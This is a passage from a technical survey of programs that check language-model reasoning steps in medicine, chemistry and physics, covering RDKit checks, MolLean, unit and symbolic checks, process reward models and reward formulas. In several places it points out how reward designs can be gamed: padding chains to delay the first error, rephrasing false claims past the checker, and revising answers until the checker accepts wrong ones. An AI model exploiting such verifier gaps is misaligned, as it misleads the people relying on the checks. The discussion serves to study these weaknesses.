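A triple's absence from the graph doesn't make it false, just as a failed document search doesn't refute a step. MedReason allows for gaps by letting GPT-4o write its own reasoning, but the graph provides no assurance that this reasoning is correct. MedCEG's references have gaps too. Mu and colleagues compared 1,000 of Gemini's explanations with the published papers behind the cases, and a language model judged that the explanations contained 82% of the papers' key evidence. A chain that used the other 18% would receive no extra reward for it. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that a flawed graph can reinforce incorrect reasoning.

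Accepting several reasoning paths can reduce this problem. Lu and colleagues collect about five reference chains per question and score a new chain against the one it matches best. This helps if the references differ in substance. However, they all come from the same model, so a sound line of reasoning that this model never produces will still score badly.

Matching errors are harder to notice because the program returns a normal-looking result. In the medulloblastoma question, the patient had swelling of both optic discs, where the optic nerves enter the eyes. This swelling suggests raised pressure inside the skull. MedReason's program matched the swelling to the node "Abnormality of the optic disc", which also covers conditions unrelated to pressure. Any path from that node starts with a less specific finding than the patient had.

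The extraction step can also repair a faulty chain before it is scored. MedCEG prompts the language model to add "bridging" triples where an essential step is missing. For example, if a text goes straight from a lump to a cancer diagnosis, the model must add that the patient had a biopsy. Mu and colleagues appear to use the same extraction method on the chains generated during training. If so, a chain that skipped the biopsy could still receive credit for it.

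## Checking chemistry steps with molecular software and mechanism rules

Chemists also describe molecules as graphs, with atoms as nodes and bonds as links. Unlike a medical knowledge graph, which always has gaps, a molecule's graph lists every atom and bond. If a step claims that a molecule contains a nitro group and the graph has none, the step is false. A program can therefore determine whether many steps about structure are correct without a search or a judge.

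### Molecules as text

Language models usually read and write molecules in SMILES, a notation that puts the graph on one line. Aspirin is

`CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`

Each letter is an atom, "=" is a double bond, and parentheses enclose branches. Lower-case letters are atoms in an aromatic ring, and the two 1s mark where the ring closes. Most hydrogens don't appear because a program can calculate how many each atom has.

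RDKit, a free software library, turns a SMILES string back into a graph. The same molecule can have several SMILES strings (`CCO` and `OCC` are both ethanol), so RDKit converts them to a standard form before comparing them. To find part of a molecule, it uses SMARTS, a related notation for search patterns. The pattern `C(=O)[OH]` finds carboxylic acids, in which a carbon has a double bond to one oxygen and a single bond to another that carries a hydrogen.

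| Check | What the program does | Result for aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | Compares each atom's bonds with the number it can form | Passes; a neutral carbon with five bonds would fail |
| Functional group | Searches the graph for a SMARTS pattern | One carboxylic acid, no hydroxyl on the ring |
| Counts | Counts atoms, rings or bonds | One ring, 13 atoms other than hydrogen |
| Balance | Adds up atoms and charges before and after a reaction | Depends on the reaction claimed |

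*MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark made entirely of questions that RDKit can answer exactly. Its 5,111 questions ask a model to count features of a molecule, list the atoms in a feature, or write a molecule that meets given constraints. The listing questions are closest to a step check, because a model can get a count right by luck. The best of 38 open-weight models, GPT-OSS 120B, got 46.8% of the counting questions and 42.5% of the listing questions right. Bartmann and colleagues take the small gap as a sign that most correct counts come from finding the right atoms. But accuracy fell when they rewrote the same molecules as less common SMILES strings, so the models were partly relying on familiar strings.

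The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to current models, but they are still a reason to leave such checks to RDKit. *MT-MOL* (Kim, Jang and Ahn, 2025) instead uses a language model to compare each reasoning step with the proposed molecule, for instance to check whether a claimed nitro group is present, which RDKit can determine exactly.

### A balance check on aspirin

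Chemists make aspirin from salicylic acid and acetic anhydride. Suppose a model writes that the by-product is acetic acid. A program adds up the atoms:

before: C₇H₆O₃ + C₄H₆O₃ = C₁₁H₁₂O₆

after: C₉H₈O₄ + C₂H₄O₂ = C₁₁H₁₂O₆

The two sides match and neither carries a charge, so the step passes. If the model gives water as the by-product, the products add up to only C₉H₁₀O₅, and the step fails because two carbons, two hydrogens and an oxygen are missing.

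This check needs the whole equation. Chemists often write only the main reactant and the main product, and applying the rule to such shorthand would reject many sound steps. The check also can't distinguish molecules with the same formula. For example, acetic anhydride could in principle react with salicylic acid's carboxylic acid group instead of its ring hydroxyl. The product would be a different molecule with the same formula, C₉H₈O₄, so the equation would still balance. A SMARTS search would detect that this product has no carboxylic acid group, but only if a step included the claim that it had one.

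### Checking a chain field by field

Steps in ordinary prose are hard for a program to read, so Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to States*, make the model fill in a template. Their benchmark, ChemCoTBench-V2, has 5,620 questions on understanding molecules, editing them, improving their properties and predicting reactions. Bartmann and colleagues criticise the original ChemCoTBench for relying on language models as judges; the new version uses programs instead.

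To swap one group in a molecule for another, the template asks for six steps:

1. Name the atom where the change happens, the group that leaves and the group that arrives.
2. Count the atoms in the group that leaves.
3. Count the atoms in the group that arrives.
4. Write the product.
5. Compare the number of atoms before and after.
6. Compare the number of rings before and after.

Each step has a short explanation, which nobody checks, and a field that a program can read. *Intrinsic* checks use only the question and the model's own fields, for example to test whether the product is a valid molecule and whether the atom counts are right. *Reference* checks compare the fields with a stored chain. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were given the correct answer when they wrote the stored chains, and a program discarded the chains that failed its tests.

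A chain passes only if every check of that kind passes. These are averages over eight commercial and open models:

| Task family | All intrinsic checks pass | All reference checks pass |
|---|---|---|
| Editing molecules | 64.8% | 54.3% |
| Understanding molecules | 31.0% | 31.9% |
| Predicting reactions | 38.6% | 22.6% |

Formatting errors explain little of this, since the models met at least 97% of the template's formal requirements on average. In one failed edit, a model replaced a fluorine atom with a small ring but reused a ring-closure digit from the rest of the molecule, which made the ring count wrong. Right answers also often came with failed checks. When asked whether two SMILES strings describe the same molecule, the models were right 86.9% of the time, but only 29.9% of their chains matched the reference in every field.

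The benchmark probably causes some of the failures. When asked for the next elementary step of a reaction, none of the eight models matched the reference in every field even once in 200 attempts, although the best model gave the right product 55% of the time. This suggests a fault in the comparison. A reference check can also reject a sound chain that takes another route, and Guo and colleagues say that agreement with the reference doesn't test every valid rationale.

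Three chemists also judged the steps of 300 chains. The program agreed with their majority verdict on 87.4% of steps (kappa 0.74), and the chemists agreed with one another on 90.1% (kappa 0.79). The program's two figures imply a chance agreement of about 52%, so it can't have done well just by approving nearly everything. This is strong agreement for a verifier, though it applies to steps that the template had already made easy to check. Most disagreements came from tasks with several acceptable routes, such as planning a synthesis backwards from its product.

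### Fabricated groups behind right answers

Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, check ordinary prose instead. Their program uses a hand-built list of synonyms to find the names of functional groups, rings and classes of molecule, and turns each one into an RDKit test. It then runs these tests on the molecules in the question, the model's answer and, for some tasks, the correct answer. A group that appears in none of them counts as *fabricated*.

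Each response gets four scores from 0 to 100, where higher is worse:

| Location | Internal fault | External fault |
|---|---|---|
| In the chain | The chain contradicts itself | The chain names a fabricated group |
| In the answer | The molecule is invalid or breaks an instruction | The molecule departs from the correct structure or the task's constraints |

The overall score is a weighted average, with weights of 0.15 and 0.25 for the two chain faults and 0.25 and 0.35 for the two answer faults. For structural claims, the fabrication score is

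fabrication = s × (fabricated claims / all claims)

where s is 75 when the task is to write a molecule from a description and 60 for other tasks. If one claim in four is fabricated in a chain of the first kind, the score is 75 × 0.25 = 18.75.

Li and colleagues tested four models on 12 tasks. Their most detailed results are for Chem-R, an 8-billion-parameter chemistry model, on 3,300 descriptions of molecules. It wrote exactly the right molecule 41% of the time, but about 31% of those right answers had at least one fabricated claim in their reasoning chains. One chain described nitrogen atoms in a molecule that has none. Subtraction from the published percentages gives a rate of about 37% for the wrong answers, only slightly higher.

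The definition of "grounded" may be part of the reason. The check measures whether the chain describes some molecule relevant to the task. A claim counts as grounded if it fits the model's own answer, so a chain that accurately describes the wrong molecule gets a clean score.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the claims affected the answer. On 669 questions that Chem-R had answered correctly, they replaced functional groups with wrong ones, first in the chain and then in the question. Changing the chain made 5.1% of the answers wrong, while changing the question made 41.3% wrong. Among chains that contained a SMILES fragment, replacing the fragment with a wrong structure made 11.4% of the answers wrong, compared with 5.7% for wrong group names. The claims that are easiest to check therefore had little effect on the answer, but checking them still protects a chemist who reads the chain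 as an explanation.

### Training a model to stop inventing groups

Chem-R's own training shows how little a reward for right answers does about fabrication. The general model it started from fabricated 34.7% of its structural claims. Training on worked chemistry examples reduced this to 22.1%, and reinforcement learning on answers alone left it at 22.6%. Li and colleagues then continued the training with 80,000 examples and a new reward:

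reward = 0.1 × format + 0.4 × answer (only if nothing is fabricated) + 0.4 × (1 − overall score / 100) + 0.2 × grounded

grounded = 2 × (verified groups, up to five) / 5 × verified / (verified + fabricated)

Suppose two chains reach the right molecule in the right format. Both list three real groups, but the second also lists an invented one. With no other faults, the first earns 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.24 = 1.14. The second loses the 0.4 for its answer and earns about 0.66. Without the condition on the answer reward, it would have earned 1.06, only 0.08 less than the first.

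The resulting model, Chem-R-Faithful, fabricated 4.3% of its claims, and its task scores did not measurably fall. This is the clearest evidence so far that a deterministic check can make a model's chains more accurate without reducing the number of correct answers. But the program that supplied the reward also measured the improvement, so the model could have learned to phrase false claims in ways the program misses. One author checked 257 extracted claims and found the program had read 249 correctly, but nobody counted the claims it missed. The result also comes from a single training run.

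The new model wrote its complete answer inside the chain in 22% of cases, up from 14%. Li and colleagues suggest that it may be choosing a molecule early and then describing it. That would satisfy the check even if the reasoning were no better.

### MolLean: accepting or rejecting each edit

The programs so far read a chain after the model has written it. In *MolLean* (Li and Bian, 2026), the chain is a series of operations on a stored molecule. The core of the system runs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The model proposes an operation, such as adding an atom or breaking a bond, to the kernel, which applies the rules. The kernel either accepts the operation and updates the molecule, or rejects it and returns a reason, leaving the molecule unchanged. The program keeps fragments that break off in a separate pool so that it can still count their atoms.

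In one test reaction, an oxygen must replace a chlorine on a carbon that already has four bonds. The model first tried to add the bond to oxygen before removing the chlorine. The kernel rejected this because the carbon would have had five bonds. The model then submitted both changes as one operation, which the kernel accepted, and reached the right product.

In Li and Bian's system, the Lean kernel counts atoms, bonds, rings and common functional groups itself. For other properties, it gets a number from an outside program, usually RDKit, and checks only whether that number supports the claim. Lean therefore guarantees that the numbers are compared correctly, but not that the numbers themselves are correct. One task was to produce a molecule with a higher QED, a score for how much a molecule resembles known drugs. The model removed three atoms, each by a legal edit, but RDKit calculated that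 QED had fallen from 0.674 to 0.573, so the claim of an increase failed. A revised molecule scored 0.767 and passed.

Li and Bian tested the system with Qwen3.6-27B on 8,800 questions. In the version below, the model could revise a rejected chain up to eight times:

| Task | Right answers, ordinary chain | Right answers, MolLean | Chains accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a molecule with given atom counts | 42.0% | 88.8% | 93.4% |
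| Predict a reaction's product | 35.0% | 62.8% | 88.2% |
| Find the reactants for a product | 3.0% | 20.8% | 88.2% |
| Write a molecule from a description | 18.1% | 33.1% | 79.0% |

Some of the gain may come from the extra attempts, since the ordinary chain had only one. A version that gave the model feedback after each edit did even better on reactions, getting 66.4% of products and 27.4% of reactants right.

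The last column shows how reliably acceptance indicates a right answer. For atom counts, the claim the kernel checks is nearly the same as the question, so most accepted chains are right. For a description of a molecule, the model has to translate more into checks. On that task, the kernel accepted 2,608 chains, of which 1,075 (41%) were right. It accepted no chain for the other 692 questions, and only 17 of those answers were right, so rejection was good evidence of a wrong answer.

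Revision can also lead a model to give answers that pass the kernel's checks but are still wrong. When the model was finding reactants, its acceptance rate rose from 57.4% after two revisions to 88.2% after eight, but its accuracy rose only from 20.4% to 20.8%. In another case, a description specified a salt made of two separate ions. The model proposed the right salt, but the kernel rejected it because the ions weren't joined by a bond. The model then removed the chloride and the claim that the molecule contained chlorine, and the kernel accepted this incorrect answer.

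### Following the electrons

A mechanism describes a reaction as a series of elementary steps, each of which moves electrons to make or break bonds. Chemists draw a curly arrow for a pair of electrons and a half-headed arrow, called a fishhook, for a single one. Without a catalyst, a textbook mechanism for aspirin has three steps:

1. The oxygen of the hydroxyl group on salicylic acid's ring gives a pair of electrons to a carbon in acetic anhydride. One of the two bonds between that carbon and its own oxygen opens at the same time.
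2. The double bond forms again, and an acetate ion leaves.
3. The acetate ion takes a hydrogen ion and becomes acetic acid. Aspirin remains.

A program can check that each step keeps the same atoms, electrons and total charge. If a model leaves out the second half of step 1, the carbon ends up with five bonds and the step fails. MolLean's combined edit also avoids a five-bond carbon, but it makes and breaks the bonds at once, whereas textbooks usually describe that reaction, like this one, as passing through an intermediate. A chain can therefore satisfy MolLean and reach the right product while skipping part of the mechanism.

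*Lewis-labeled graphs* (2026) turns arrows into exact operations. Every place that holds electrons has a weight w, which is 2 for a bond and 1 for an unpaired electron. If Δ is the change at each place, any set of arrows satisfies

Σ w × Δ = 0

When a bond splits evenly, two fishhook arrows each move one electron, one to each atom. The bond order changes by −1 and each atom gains one unpaired electron, so the total electron change is 2 × (−1) + 1 + 1 = 0. If a model draws only one of the arrows, half a bond is left over, but the total is still 2 × (−½) + 1 = 0. A conservation check alone would therefore miss the mistake. The program rejects the step because it requires every change to be a whole number.

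These rules exclude impossible intermediates but allow many implausible ones. For example, a positively charged carbon attached to three other carbons is a common intermediate, but one attached to a single carbon is usually far too unstable to form in solution. Both are valid structures with the right number of electrons, so choosing the first over the second requires knowing their energies.

Examples of real mechanisms could supply some of that knowledge, but experts have to label them. *Mechanistic Reaction Prediction via Discrete Flow Matching on Graph-Structured Electron Occupation* (2026) describes two earlier collections, one with 2,989 steps and a later one with more than two million, and argues that the need for expert labels limits this approach. Its model, MAELLE, avoids the labels by learning from the net movement of electrons between reactants and products, but this doesn't establish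 the order of the steps.

Templates can also produce many examples. *Mechanism-Level Chemical Reaction Simulation with Electron Bookkeeping Transformer* (2026) gets its training data by applying templates of known mechanisms to reported reactions. In 65.1% of the resulting steps, four single electrons move. The overall reactions are experimental, but the individual steps are inferred from the templates, so a verifier trained on them would learn which mechanisms chemists expect.

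*oMeBench* (2025) tests language models on expert-annotated reaction mechanisms and scores the mechanism instead of the final product. It finds that models have some chemical intuition but struggle to reason consistently through long or complex mechanisms. Scoring against expert annotations can penalise steps that satisfy conservation rules but are chemically implausible.

### Possible steps and actual reactions

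A step can pass every structural check and still fail in the laboratory. Suppose a model proposes to make aspirin from salicylic acid and acetic acid, with water as the by-product. This time water is right:

C₇H₆O₃ + C₂H₄O₂ = C₉H₈O₄ + H₂O

Both sides of the equation add up to C₉H₁₀O₅, and every molecule is valid. But counting atoms or electrons would not reveal that hydroxyl groups on aromatic rings react poorly with ordinary carboxylic acids, which is why chemists use the anhydride instead.

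| Claim about making aspirin | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| Aspirin contains a carboxylic acid | A SMARTS search |
| Salicylic acid and acetic anhydride give aspirin and water | An atom balance, which rejects it |
| The ring's hydroxyl group reacts, not the acid group | Experiment or expert knowledge |
| The reaction takes 15 minutes at a given temperature | Experiment |
| The yield is 80% | Experiment |

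Bartmann and colleagues leave reaction outcomes, solubility and biological activity out of their benchmark because no program can compute them exactly. Even some of MolLean's "measurements" are estimates. RDKit always returns the same value for how readily a given molecule dissolves in oil rather than water, but it calculates that value from the molecule's structure, so a laboratory measurement may differ.

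Guo and colleagues found that reasoning chains can pass a program's checks even when their answers are wrong. One of their tasks gives a model a reaction and three sets of conditions and asks it to rank them by yield. A program can check that the model compared every pair, that its preferences don't form a circle and that the final ranking follows from them. On average, 99.4% of chains passed these checks, but the models' accuracy was only 35.3%, close to the one in three expected from guessing if the score counts only the top choice. When the models had to predict a yield directly, their average errors ranged from 23 to 31 percentage points. Without the recorded experiment, the program can check only that a predicted yield is a number from 0 to 100 and matches the model's final answer, so predictions of 20% and 90% for the same reaction would both pass.

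## Checking physics steps with units and symbolic algebra

Most steps in a physics derivation are equations, and a program can check an equation more easily than a predicted yield. It can compare the units on the two sides and test whether each line of algebra follows from the one before. But an equation can pass both tests and still describe the wrong situation.

Take a simple collision. A 1 kg body moving at 4 m/s strikes a 1 kg body at rest, and the two stick together. The collision conserves momentum, which is mass times velocity, so their speed v afterwards follows from

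1 × 4 = (1 + 1) × v, which gives v = 2 m/s

A model might conserve kinetic energy instead:

½ × 1 × 4² = ½ × (1 + 1) × v², which gives v = √8 ≈ 2.83 m/s

This is wrong because bodies that stick together turn some of their kinetic energy into heat and deformation. Here they lose 4 of the original 8 joules.

### What each check can catch

Dimensional analysis breaks every quantity into basic dimensions such as mass, length and time. Two quantities can be equal, or be added together, only if their dimensions match. Kinetic energy is ½mv², which has the unit kg·m²/s². If a model writes ½mv, the unit comes out as kg·m/s and the step fails the check. If the model writes mv², the unit is right and the step passes, although the value is twice what it should be. Dimensional analysis can't detect a wrong numerical factor, a wrong sign, or a final velocity in place of an initial one.

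Symbolic equivalence is stricter. A computer algebra program such as SymPy subtracts one expression from another and simplifies the difference, which must be zero:

mv² − ½mv² = ½mv², so the two expressions differ

This check compares the step with either the previous line or a stored formula. It can't test mv² if that is the first line of the chain and the program has no definition of kinetic energy.

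| Step | Units | Algebra | Physical law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetic energy is ½mv | Fail | Fail | Not tested |
| Kinetic energy is mv² | Pass | Fail | Not tested |
| Kinetic energy is conserved, so v = 2.83 m/s | Pass | Pass | Wrong |
| Momentum is conserved, so v = 2 m/s | Pass | Pass | Right |

Algebra programs sometimes fail to recognise that two expressions are equal. *P1-VL* (2026), which trains models on physics olympiad problems, therefore checks the final answer with SymPy's rules first, then uses a language model to catch correct answers the rules miss. *PHYBench* (2025) scores the symbolic answers to its 500 problems both for accuracy and by edit distance, which measures how much one expression must change to become another. Edit distance is reasonable for grading, but it treats ½mv² and mv² as close even though they differ by a factor of two.

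Unit checks can also be much weaker than dimensional analysis. The reward for *Physics-R1* (2026) gives 1 for a right answer and adds 0.1 if the answer is in the required format, 0.15 if SymPy recognises every unit in the text, and 0.2 if SymPy can read a fraction in the working. It does not test whether the units agree. The program caps the total at 1, so the bonuses only raise the reward for wrong answers. The wrong answer of 2.83 m/s could earn 0.45.

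For about 3,100 problems, the same program subtracts 0.25 if the answer misses a stored conservation balance by more than 5%. This could catch an answer that uses the wrong conservation law. If the question asked for the final momentum, the energy method would give 2 × 2.83 = 5.66 kg·m/s, about 40% above the correct 4 kg·m/s.

### Neuro-symbolic PRM: separating the calculation from the choice of law

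Zi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic PRM*, have a program check each calculation and a PRM judge whether it was the right calculation to do. The model solving the problem must write its chain in a fixed format. It starts from a list of given quantities, each with a name, a value and a unit. Each step then names an operation, points to its inputs and states the result. The library contains 128 calculations, from addition to the ideal gas law, and 15 logical operations, such as substituting one equation into another. The collision could look like this:

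| Operation | Inputs | Stated result |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate momentum | m₁ = 1 kg, u = 4 m/s | p = 4 kg·m/s |
| Add | m₁ = 1 kg, m₂ = 1 kg | M = 2 kg |
| Divide | p, M | v = 2 m/s |

As in MolLean, the program carries out each operation itself. A step passes if it meets three conditions:

1. It follows the format, and its inputs have the types that the operation expects.
2. Its number is close enough to the computed one: |computed − stated| / |computed| < 0.00001.
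3. Its unit is equivalent to the computed one according to Pint, a Python library that treats joules and kg·m²/s² as the same.

Suppose a model calls the kinetic energy operation for the first body and states 16 J. The program computes 8 J and rejects the step. But if the model builds mv² from the general operations for powers and multiplication, the program also gets 16 J and accepts the step. The program can catch this error only if the model names the quantity it is calculating.

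The tolerance is stricter than textbook practice. Rounding √8 to 2.83 gives a relative error of about 0.0006, so the step fails, whereas 2.8284 passes. With enough digits, the whole energy solution passes.

The choice between energy and momentum is left to the PRM. Zi and colleagues train it on pairs of steps that both pass the program. For each correct step, GPT-5.2 proposes either a different formula or a different variable with the same unit, and the program recalculates the result. The loss for a pair is

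loss = max(0, 0.5 − (score of correct step − score of altered step))

If the two scores are 0.8 and 0.6, the loss is 0.3. It reaches zero once the gap is at least 0.5.

In the paper's example, the task is to find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 3 m/s. The correct step gives 9 J, while the altered step correctly calculates the momentum instead, 6 kg·m/s. A program could reject the altered step by checking its unit against the unit of energy. This makes the case easier than the collision, where both solutions end in metres per second.

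When solving a problem, the system keeps eight partial chains and has the model write four possible next steps for each. The program discards the invalid ones and the PRM ranks the rest, which reduced the number of PRM runs by 28%. The table gives average results on mathematics benchmarks, including those for the final PRM that Zhang and colleagues at Qwen trained:

| Method | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
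|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Not applicable | 48.1% |
| Qwen's PRM | 73.5 | 46.8% |
| New PRM alone | 68.8 | 47.8% |
| New PRM with the program | 74.2 | 51.5% |

Without the program, the new PRM is no better than a majority vote. Adding the program makes the system slightly better than Qwen's PRM at finding errors and more clearly better at choosing answers.

The ablations suggest that PRMs benefit from training on both kinds of altered step. PRMs trained only on changed formulas reached an F1 score of 71.2, and those trained only on changed variables reached 70.9, compared with 75.4 for a mixture. (The main results give 74.2 for the mixture, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) In another ablation, the fixed format alone had almost no effect, while adding the program raised the score on a set of competition problems by 4.3 points.

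Zi and colleagues also compared their fixed operations with free-form Python on 100 longer mathematics problems. Their system solved 78% of the problems, and Python solved 67%. Flawed logic ran without raising an error in 21% of cases with Python and 5% with the fixed operations.

Mathematics problems rarely involve units, so these results provide little evidence about the unit check. For science questions, the team trained the PRM further on 1,000 correct and 1,000 altered solutions from physics and chemistry. Adding the program then raised accuracy by an average of 3.6 points. The team concludes that failures in physical reasoning come mainly from structural and dimensional breakdowns, such as incorrect unit conversions. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it doesn't separate unit errors from arithmetic errors, and the accuracy gain doesn't show how many errors of other kinds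 remain.

### Axiomatic World Modeling: stating the physics first

Checking steps one at a time can miss that the whole chain is about a different problem. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning*, call this modeling drift. In one example, a ball slides along a horizontal rail from A to B and then along an arc of radius R into an electric field. A model writes that B is higher than A by R, although the rail is horizontal. Its energy equation then gives v² = −gR, which is impossible. The model removes this contradiction by setting the electric field to zero instead of correcting the height.

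Yang and colleagues train models to state the physics before solving a problem. The model lists the objects, the constraints, a representation such as a timeline, the governing equations and a plan. For the collision, it should state that the bodies stick together and outside forces are negligible, and choose conservation of momentum.

GPT-4o-mini extracts three kinds of information from this description and from a reference version: which law governs which quantity, which variable links two laws, and which assumption a law depends on. A program computes an F1 score for each kind and averages the three to give the modeling reward.

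A second reward covers the derivation. The model writes it in pseudocode, a small language model translates that into Python, and a checker runs the result. For each problem, a language model builds the checker from 147 templates of physical laws. The team extracted these templates from the reference solutions of PhysReason, a benchmark of 1,200 problems. Building checkers for all 1,080 training problems cost $5.35. A checker runs about seven tests on average, of three kinds:

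| Kind of test | Example for the collision | Result for v = 2.83 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Physical invariant | Is total momentum the same before and after? | Fails: 4 before, 5.66 after |
| Trace consistency | Does v follow from the model's own earlier values? | Passes |
| Response to a change | If the initial speed rises by 10%, does v also rise by 10%? | Passes |

The solving reward is the share of tests passed, which would be 2/3 here. The last test passes because v is proportional to the initial speed under either law. Making the second body 10% heavier would distinguish the two laws, since v should fall by 4.8% but falls by only 2.4% if the model uses conservation of energy.

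The checker uses laws from the problem and its reference solution, not the assumptions stated in the model's solution. A solution that states that kinetic energy is conserved, and applies this consistently, still fails the momentum test.

A model can also state the right physics and then misapply it. In two chains for a version of the rail problem, the model identified the same forces. In one of them, it wrote that the vertical forces cancel and concluded that the ball's kinetic energy doesn't change, which ignores the work done by the horizontal force. It gave a speed of √(gR) instead of √(3gR). The units are right, but a test that compares the work done with the change in kinetic energy would catch the error.

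The total reward gives 40% to modeling, 40% to solving and 20% to the final answer. On 120 held-out PhysReason problems, Qwen3-VL-8B reached 47.9% accuracy with this reward, compared with 37.1% for the best reward from a language-model judge and 32.8% for a reward based only on the final answer. Accuracy was 44.0% without the solving reward and 45.3% without the modeling reward.

Before this training, the model had imitated solutions rewritten in the new format. Without that stage, accuracy was only 37.3%, still above the 31.4% for a judge with the reference solution under the same conditions. These scores all measure final answers, so they don't show directly how often the trained model still drifts.

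The checkers accept some incorrect reasoning and penalize some correct reasoning. Among chains with right answers whose code ran, 89.7% received full marks and 4.9% were rejected outright. One correct solution about a gas lost almost half its solving reward because the checker defined W as work done *by* the gas and the model defined it as work done *on* the gas, although both conventions are standard.

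The checker's reported false-positive rate, for chains it accepts despite a wrong answer, is 15.8%. One such chain gave the bandwidth of an electrical circuit as R/(2L) instead of R/L. Both expressions have the same units, so dimensional analysis would miss this error too. Symbolic algebra would have caught it, but the checker tested the values calculated earlier, not the formula in the final answer.

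### Turning prose into something a program can run

Both systems need a translation before they can check anything, and each team reports some of its failures:

| Stage | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| Zi and colleagues: the list of given quantities is wrong or incomplete | 4.8% of validation cases |
| Zi and colleagues: the library has no operation for a step | 5.8% of steps |
| Yang and colleagues: the code crashes | 11.8% of chains |
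| Yang and colleagues: variables don't match those the checker expects | 7.0% of chains |
| Yang and colleagues: no code to run | 0.6% of chains |

As with clinical calculators, a wrong input can go unnoticed. If the parser wrongly records the first body's speed as 3 m/s, the program can still approve every later step.

When the program can't judge a step, Zi and colleagues rely on the PRM alone. This happened for 4.2% of operations on algebra and calculus problems but 38.5% of those on geometry problems. They don't report a rate for physics. If the model repeatedly fails to produce the required format, it may write ordinary prose, which a language model then tries to translate.

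In Yang and colleagues' system, the failures in the table add up to 19.4% of chains, all of which received a solving reward of zero. A sound derivation can therefore receive no solving reward because of a programming error. The 4.9% rejection rate excludes chains whose code crashed, so it must understate how much sound work the method rejects.

Neither team reports how often a translation runs but changes the meaning. This happened in the gas problem when the translator matched two variables called W that had opposite signs.

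### Rewarding a chain by its first error

Some methods avoid translation by comparing the prose with a reference solution. Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Reason, Reward, Refine*, have GPT-4o find the first step that goes wrong and put the error into one of three classes:

- *Problem miscomprehension*: the model misreads a quantity or the aim of the question.
- *Conceptual misapplication*: it uses the wrong law, or uses a law where it doesn't hold.
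- *Calculation error*: the setup is right, but the arithmetic or algebra is wrong.

If the first error is at step e of n, then

reward = e / (n + 1)

and a chain without errors earns 1. Suppose a four-step solution lists the data, conserves kinetic energy, finds v² = 8 and takes the square root. The conceptual error is at step 2, so the reward is 2/5 = 0.4. A solution that conserved momentum and slipped only in the last step would earn 4/5 = 0.8.

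The formula rewards padding. If the model adds three harmless steps before conserving kinetic energy, the first error moves to step 5 of 7 and the reward rises to 5/8 = 0.625, even though the physics hasn't improved. The training program also skips any chain with a reward above 0.9 as already correct, which would include a ten-step chain with an error in its last step (10/11 = 0.91).

The model gets different feedback for each class of error before it tries again. It may have to reread the question, receive a formula from a physics collection, or see the result of Python code that does the calculation correctly. Jaiswal and colleagues tested this on four models with 1 to 3.8 billion parameters. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose by 11 to 21 points compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting.

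Calculation errors became less common among the wrong answers of three models, falling from 56.9% to 23.5% for Phi 3.5 Mini. Conceptual errors still appeared in more than 42% of every model's wrong answers, and their share rose for two models.

A larger share of conceptual errors doesn't always mean more of them, because the total number of wrong answers fell. If the reported shares apply to all wrong answers on the relevant benchmark, conceptual errors fell from about 34% to 27% of all Phi's answers but rose from about 27% to 33% of Qwen 2.5 1.5B's. Giving a model the right formula evidently doesn't ensure that the model will use it properly.

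As with the reference checks in chemistry, a valid alternative route can lose marks. One could solve the collision by noting that the centre of mass moves at 2 m/s before and after the impact. If the reference writes out the momentum equation instead, a careless judge could call the alternative a deviation at step 1. Four human evaluators agreed well with one another when they classified errors in the models' answers, with kappa between 0.75 and 0.89, but the paper doesn't report how well GPT-4o agreed with them. Jaiswal and colleagues acknowledge that systematic errors by GPT-4o could corrupt the reward and the feedback without showing up in the accuracy figures. The results also come from single training runs.

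Recent physics benchmarks mostly score steps in a similar way, with a language model and a marking scheme:

- *OmniPhys* (2026) has the judge divide the standard solution into key steps, and a correct answer without reasoning usually loses marks.
- *TriPhysBench* (2026) has the judge rate four parts of a solution against the reference, without seeing the question.
- *PhysScope* (2026) fixes its rubrics before anyone inspects the answers, and an independent audit covers 10% of the samples.

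The rubric in *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) is more useful for diagnosis because it scores the unit and the physical principle separately. Under this rubric, the judge should accept any principle that correctly governs the problem. The answer of 2.83 m/s should get the mark for unit but not the mark for principle. Pint could score the unit more reliably than a language model could.

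### Approximations, boundary conditions and the choice of model

Physicists often replace sin θ with θ for small angles. The error is about 0.1% at 5 degrees and about 21% at 60 degrees. A unit check accepts the replacement at any angle because both quantities are dimensionless, while a strict symbolic check always rejects it because the expressions aren't identical. A numerical tolerance can accept the replacement at 5 degrees and reject it at 60, but someone has to decide how much error the problem allows.

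Boundary and initial conditions cause a different difficulty. The position of a mass on an ideal spring follows

x = A cos ωt + B sin ωt

where ω depends on the spring and the mass. Substituting this into the equation of motion gives zero for every A and B, so an algebra check accepts them all. If someone pulls the mass to x₀ and releases it from rest, only A = x₀ and B = 0 are right. A model that writes x₀ sin ωt has the right units and a valid solution of the equation, but it puts the mass at the wrong place at the start.

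Even conservation of momentum depends on a choice of model, since the answer of 2 m/s assumes that outside forces are negligible during the impact. If the second body were bolted to the floor, the equation would still have correct units and algebra, but the two bodies would not move after the impact.

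## Biology, and verifiers trained across several sciences

A physicist can test a step against a conservation law, but biologists have few laws of that kind. Suppose a model writes that losing a gene lowers the activity of a pathway, a series of molecular interactions in a cell. To find out, someone has to silence the gene and measure what happens, and the result may hold only in the type of cell they used. *CellDuality*, which trains language models to reason about cells, describes most biological outcomes as non-verifiable. Developers therefore rely on cheaper substitutes:

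| Substitute | What it can confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Database lookup | Gene Ontology, a curated database of gene functions, lists the claimed role | Whether the gene plays that role in these cells |
| Sequence tool | BLAST, a search program, finds a known protein with a similar sequence | Whether the two proteins do the same job |
| Trained biological model | The model predicts the claimed effect | Whether the prediction is right |

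### A biological model as the judge

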